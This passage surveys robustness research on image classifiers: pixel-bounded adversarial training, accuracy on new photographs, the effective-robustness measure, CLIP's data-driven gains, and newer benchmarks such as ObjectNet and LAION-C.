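Pixel-bounded training made the classifiers at least 13 times harder to fool with fine changes, but coarse changes could then fool them at only about a third of the size needed before. Dunn and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier relies mainly on texture, whereas one trained on pixel noise learns to ignore texture and depends more on coarse features. Those features can also be misleading, as when a classifier identifies an animal by the colour of the background.

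Lower clean accuracy does not explain the harm. In the test by Hsiung and colleagues, the ordinary classifier kept 27% of its clean accuracy under the combined changes, while the one given pixel-bounded training kept 14%. On MNIST digits, however, Dunn and colleagues found that pixel-bounded training neither helped nor harmed robustness to coarse changes, perhaps because such small, simple pictures have little texture to ignore.

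### Measuring accuracy on new photographs

Researchers measure the effect of a natural distribution shift by running the same classifiers on two sets of photographs collected in different ways. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, even though nobody had tried to make them harder. Classifiers that did better on the old set also did better on the new one.

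That pattern makes raw accuracy on new photographs a poor measure of robustness, because any method that produces a better classifier will raise it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is a curve, fitted to ordinary classifiers, that predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the old set. Suppose ordinary classifiers with 76% accuracy on the old set typically score 64% on the new one, and those with 80% score 69%. A method that raises a classifier from 76% to 80% on the old set and from 64% to 69% on the new one improves the classifier but leaves its effective robustness at zero. If the classifier instead stays at 76% on the old set and reaches 69% on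 the new one, its effective robustness is five points. A classifier can also have positive effective robustness and be less accurate than another on both sets, so raw accuracy still matters.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, often gave little or no robustness to natural shifts, and most training methods designed for robustness provided no effective robustness on real photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied image sets, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

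The methods in earlier sections fit this pattern. Generative Adversarial Training barely narrowed the gap between two sources of photographs, and viewpoint training gained only 1.5 points on ObjectNet.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed ObjectNet to avoid the usual ways people photograph objects. They asked people to photograph household objects at home, and specified the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle. The collection has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Classifiers of the time lost about 40 to 45 points of accuracy on it.

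In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) argued that, contrary to earlier claims, training on artificial changes can help with real ones. Their method, DeepAugment, passes training photographs through image-processing networks with randomly distorted parameters. Combined with AugMix, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes by about ten points. But methods that helped with texture did not help with photographs from other countries, and no method helped with every shift they tested.

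Success on renditions is also weak evidence of robustness in the worst case. In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 1.8% under the eight attacks, compared with 1.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Natural-shift tests measure average accuracy on a fixed set of images, so a classifier can do better on them even when a search still defeats it on almost every picture.

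### How much comes from data

The largest gains on new photographs came from a model without special robustness training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP and trained it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. They compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, which controls for the problem described above.

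| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet-style photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Artistic renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP leads the ResNet-101 on ObjectNet by 39.7 points, about 26 times the gain from viewpoint training. But the two models differed in more than their training data. CLIP was a larger network of another type, learned from text instead of labels, and had not trained specifically on ImageNet's categories.

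In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several of these explanations separately. In one experiment, they recovered the text that had accompanied more than 400,000 ImageNet photographs. Training on these photographs with their text did not give greater effective robustness than training on them with labels. They also examined the amount of data, the training objective and the use of text prompts at test time. They concluded that the robustness came mainly from the variety of the training pictures and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

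Training on varied data may teach a model to recognize objects under conditions it has never seen, or the data may already include the test conditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by separating natural photographs from renditions, such as paintings, in a large web collection. CLIP models trained only on the natural photographs did much worse on renditions than models that had also seen renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles therefore comes from having seen those styles. This makes no difference to someone who just wants a classifier that works on paintings, but it gives less assurance that CLIP will handle conditions that are rare on the web.

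Many of the older tests no longer measure how recent models handle unfamiliar changes. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web pictures already contain blur and compression flaws, so models trained on them have seen such corruptions before. They designed six distortions that should be unfamiliar even to these models. Many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, found the distortions difficult, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which people handled distorted pictures better than models did, although the result concerns average accuracy on artificial distortions.

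Large-scale pretraining also improves accuracy under a search, where robustness training should have its greatest advantage. In the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues, DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled pictures, scored 27.7% under the search and 86.1% on clean images. A smaller vision transformer with pixel-bounded training scored 25.8% and 76.8%. Because these models differ in size, a closer comparison is between two generations of ConvNeXt with 198 million parameters each. The newer one, which added self-supervised pretraining and a new normalization layer, scored 19.1% under the search, and the older one scored 10.6%.

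On real photographs, adding viewpoint training to pretrained models helped the OpenCLIP models but slightly harmed MetaCLIP, which was stronger to begin with. Robustness training may help less when a model has already seen many kinds of picture, though one model is weak evidence for that. Pretraining has not made models robust to worst-case changes either, since DINOv2 still mislabelled more than 70% of the pictures in the average attack.
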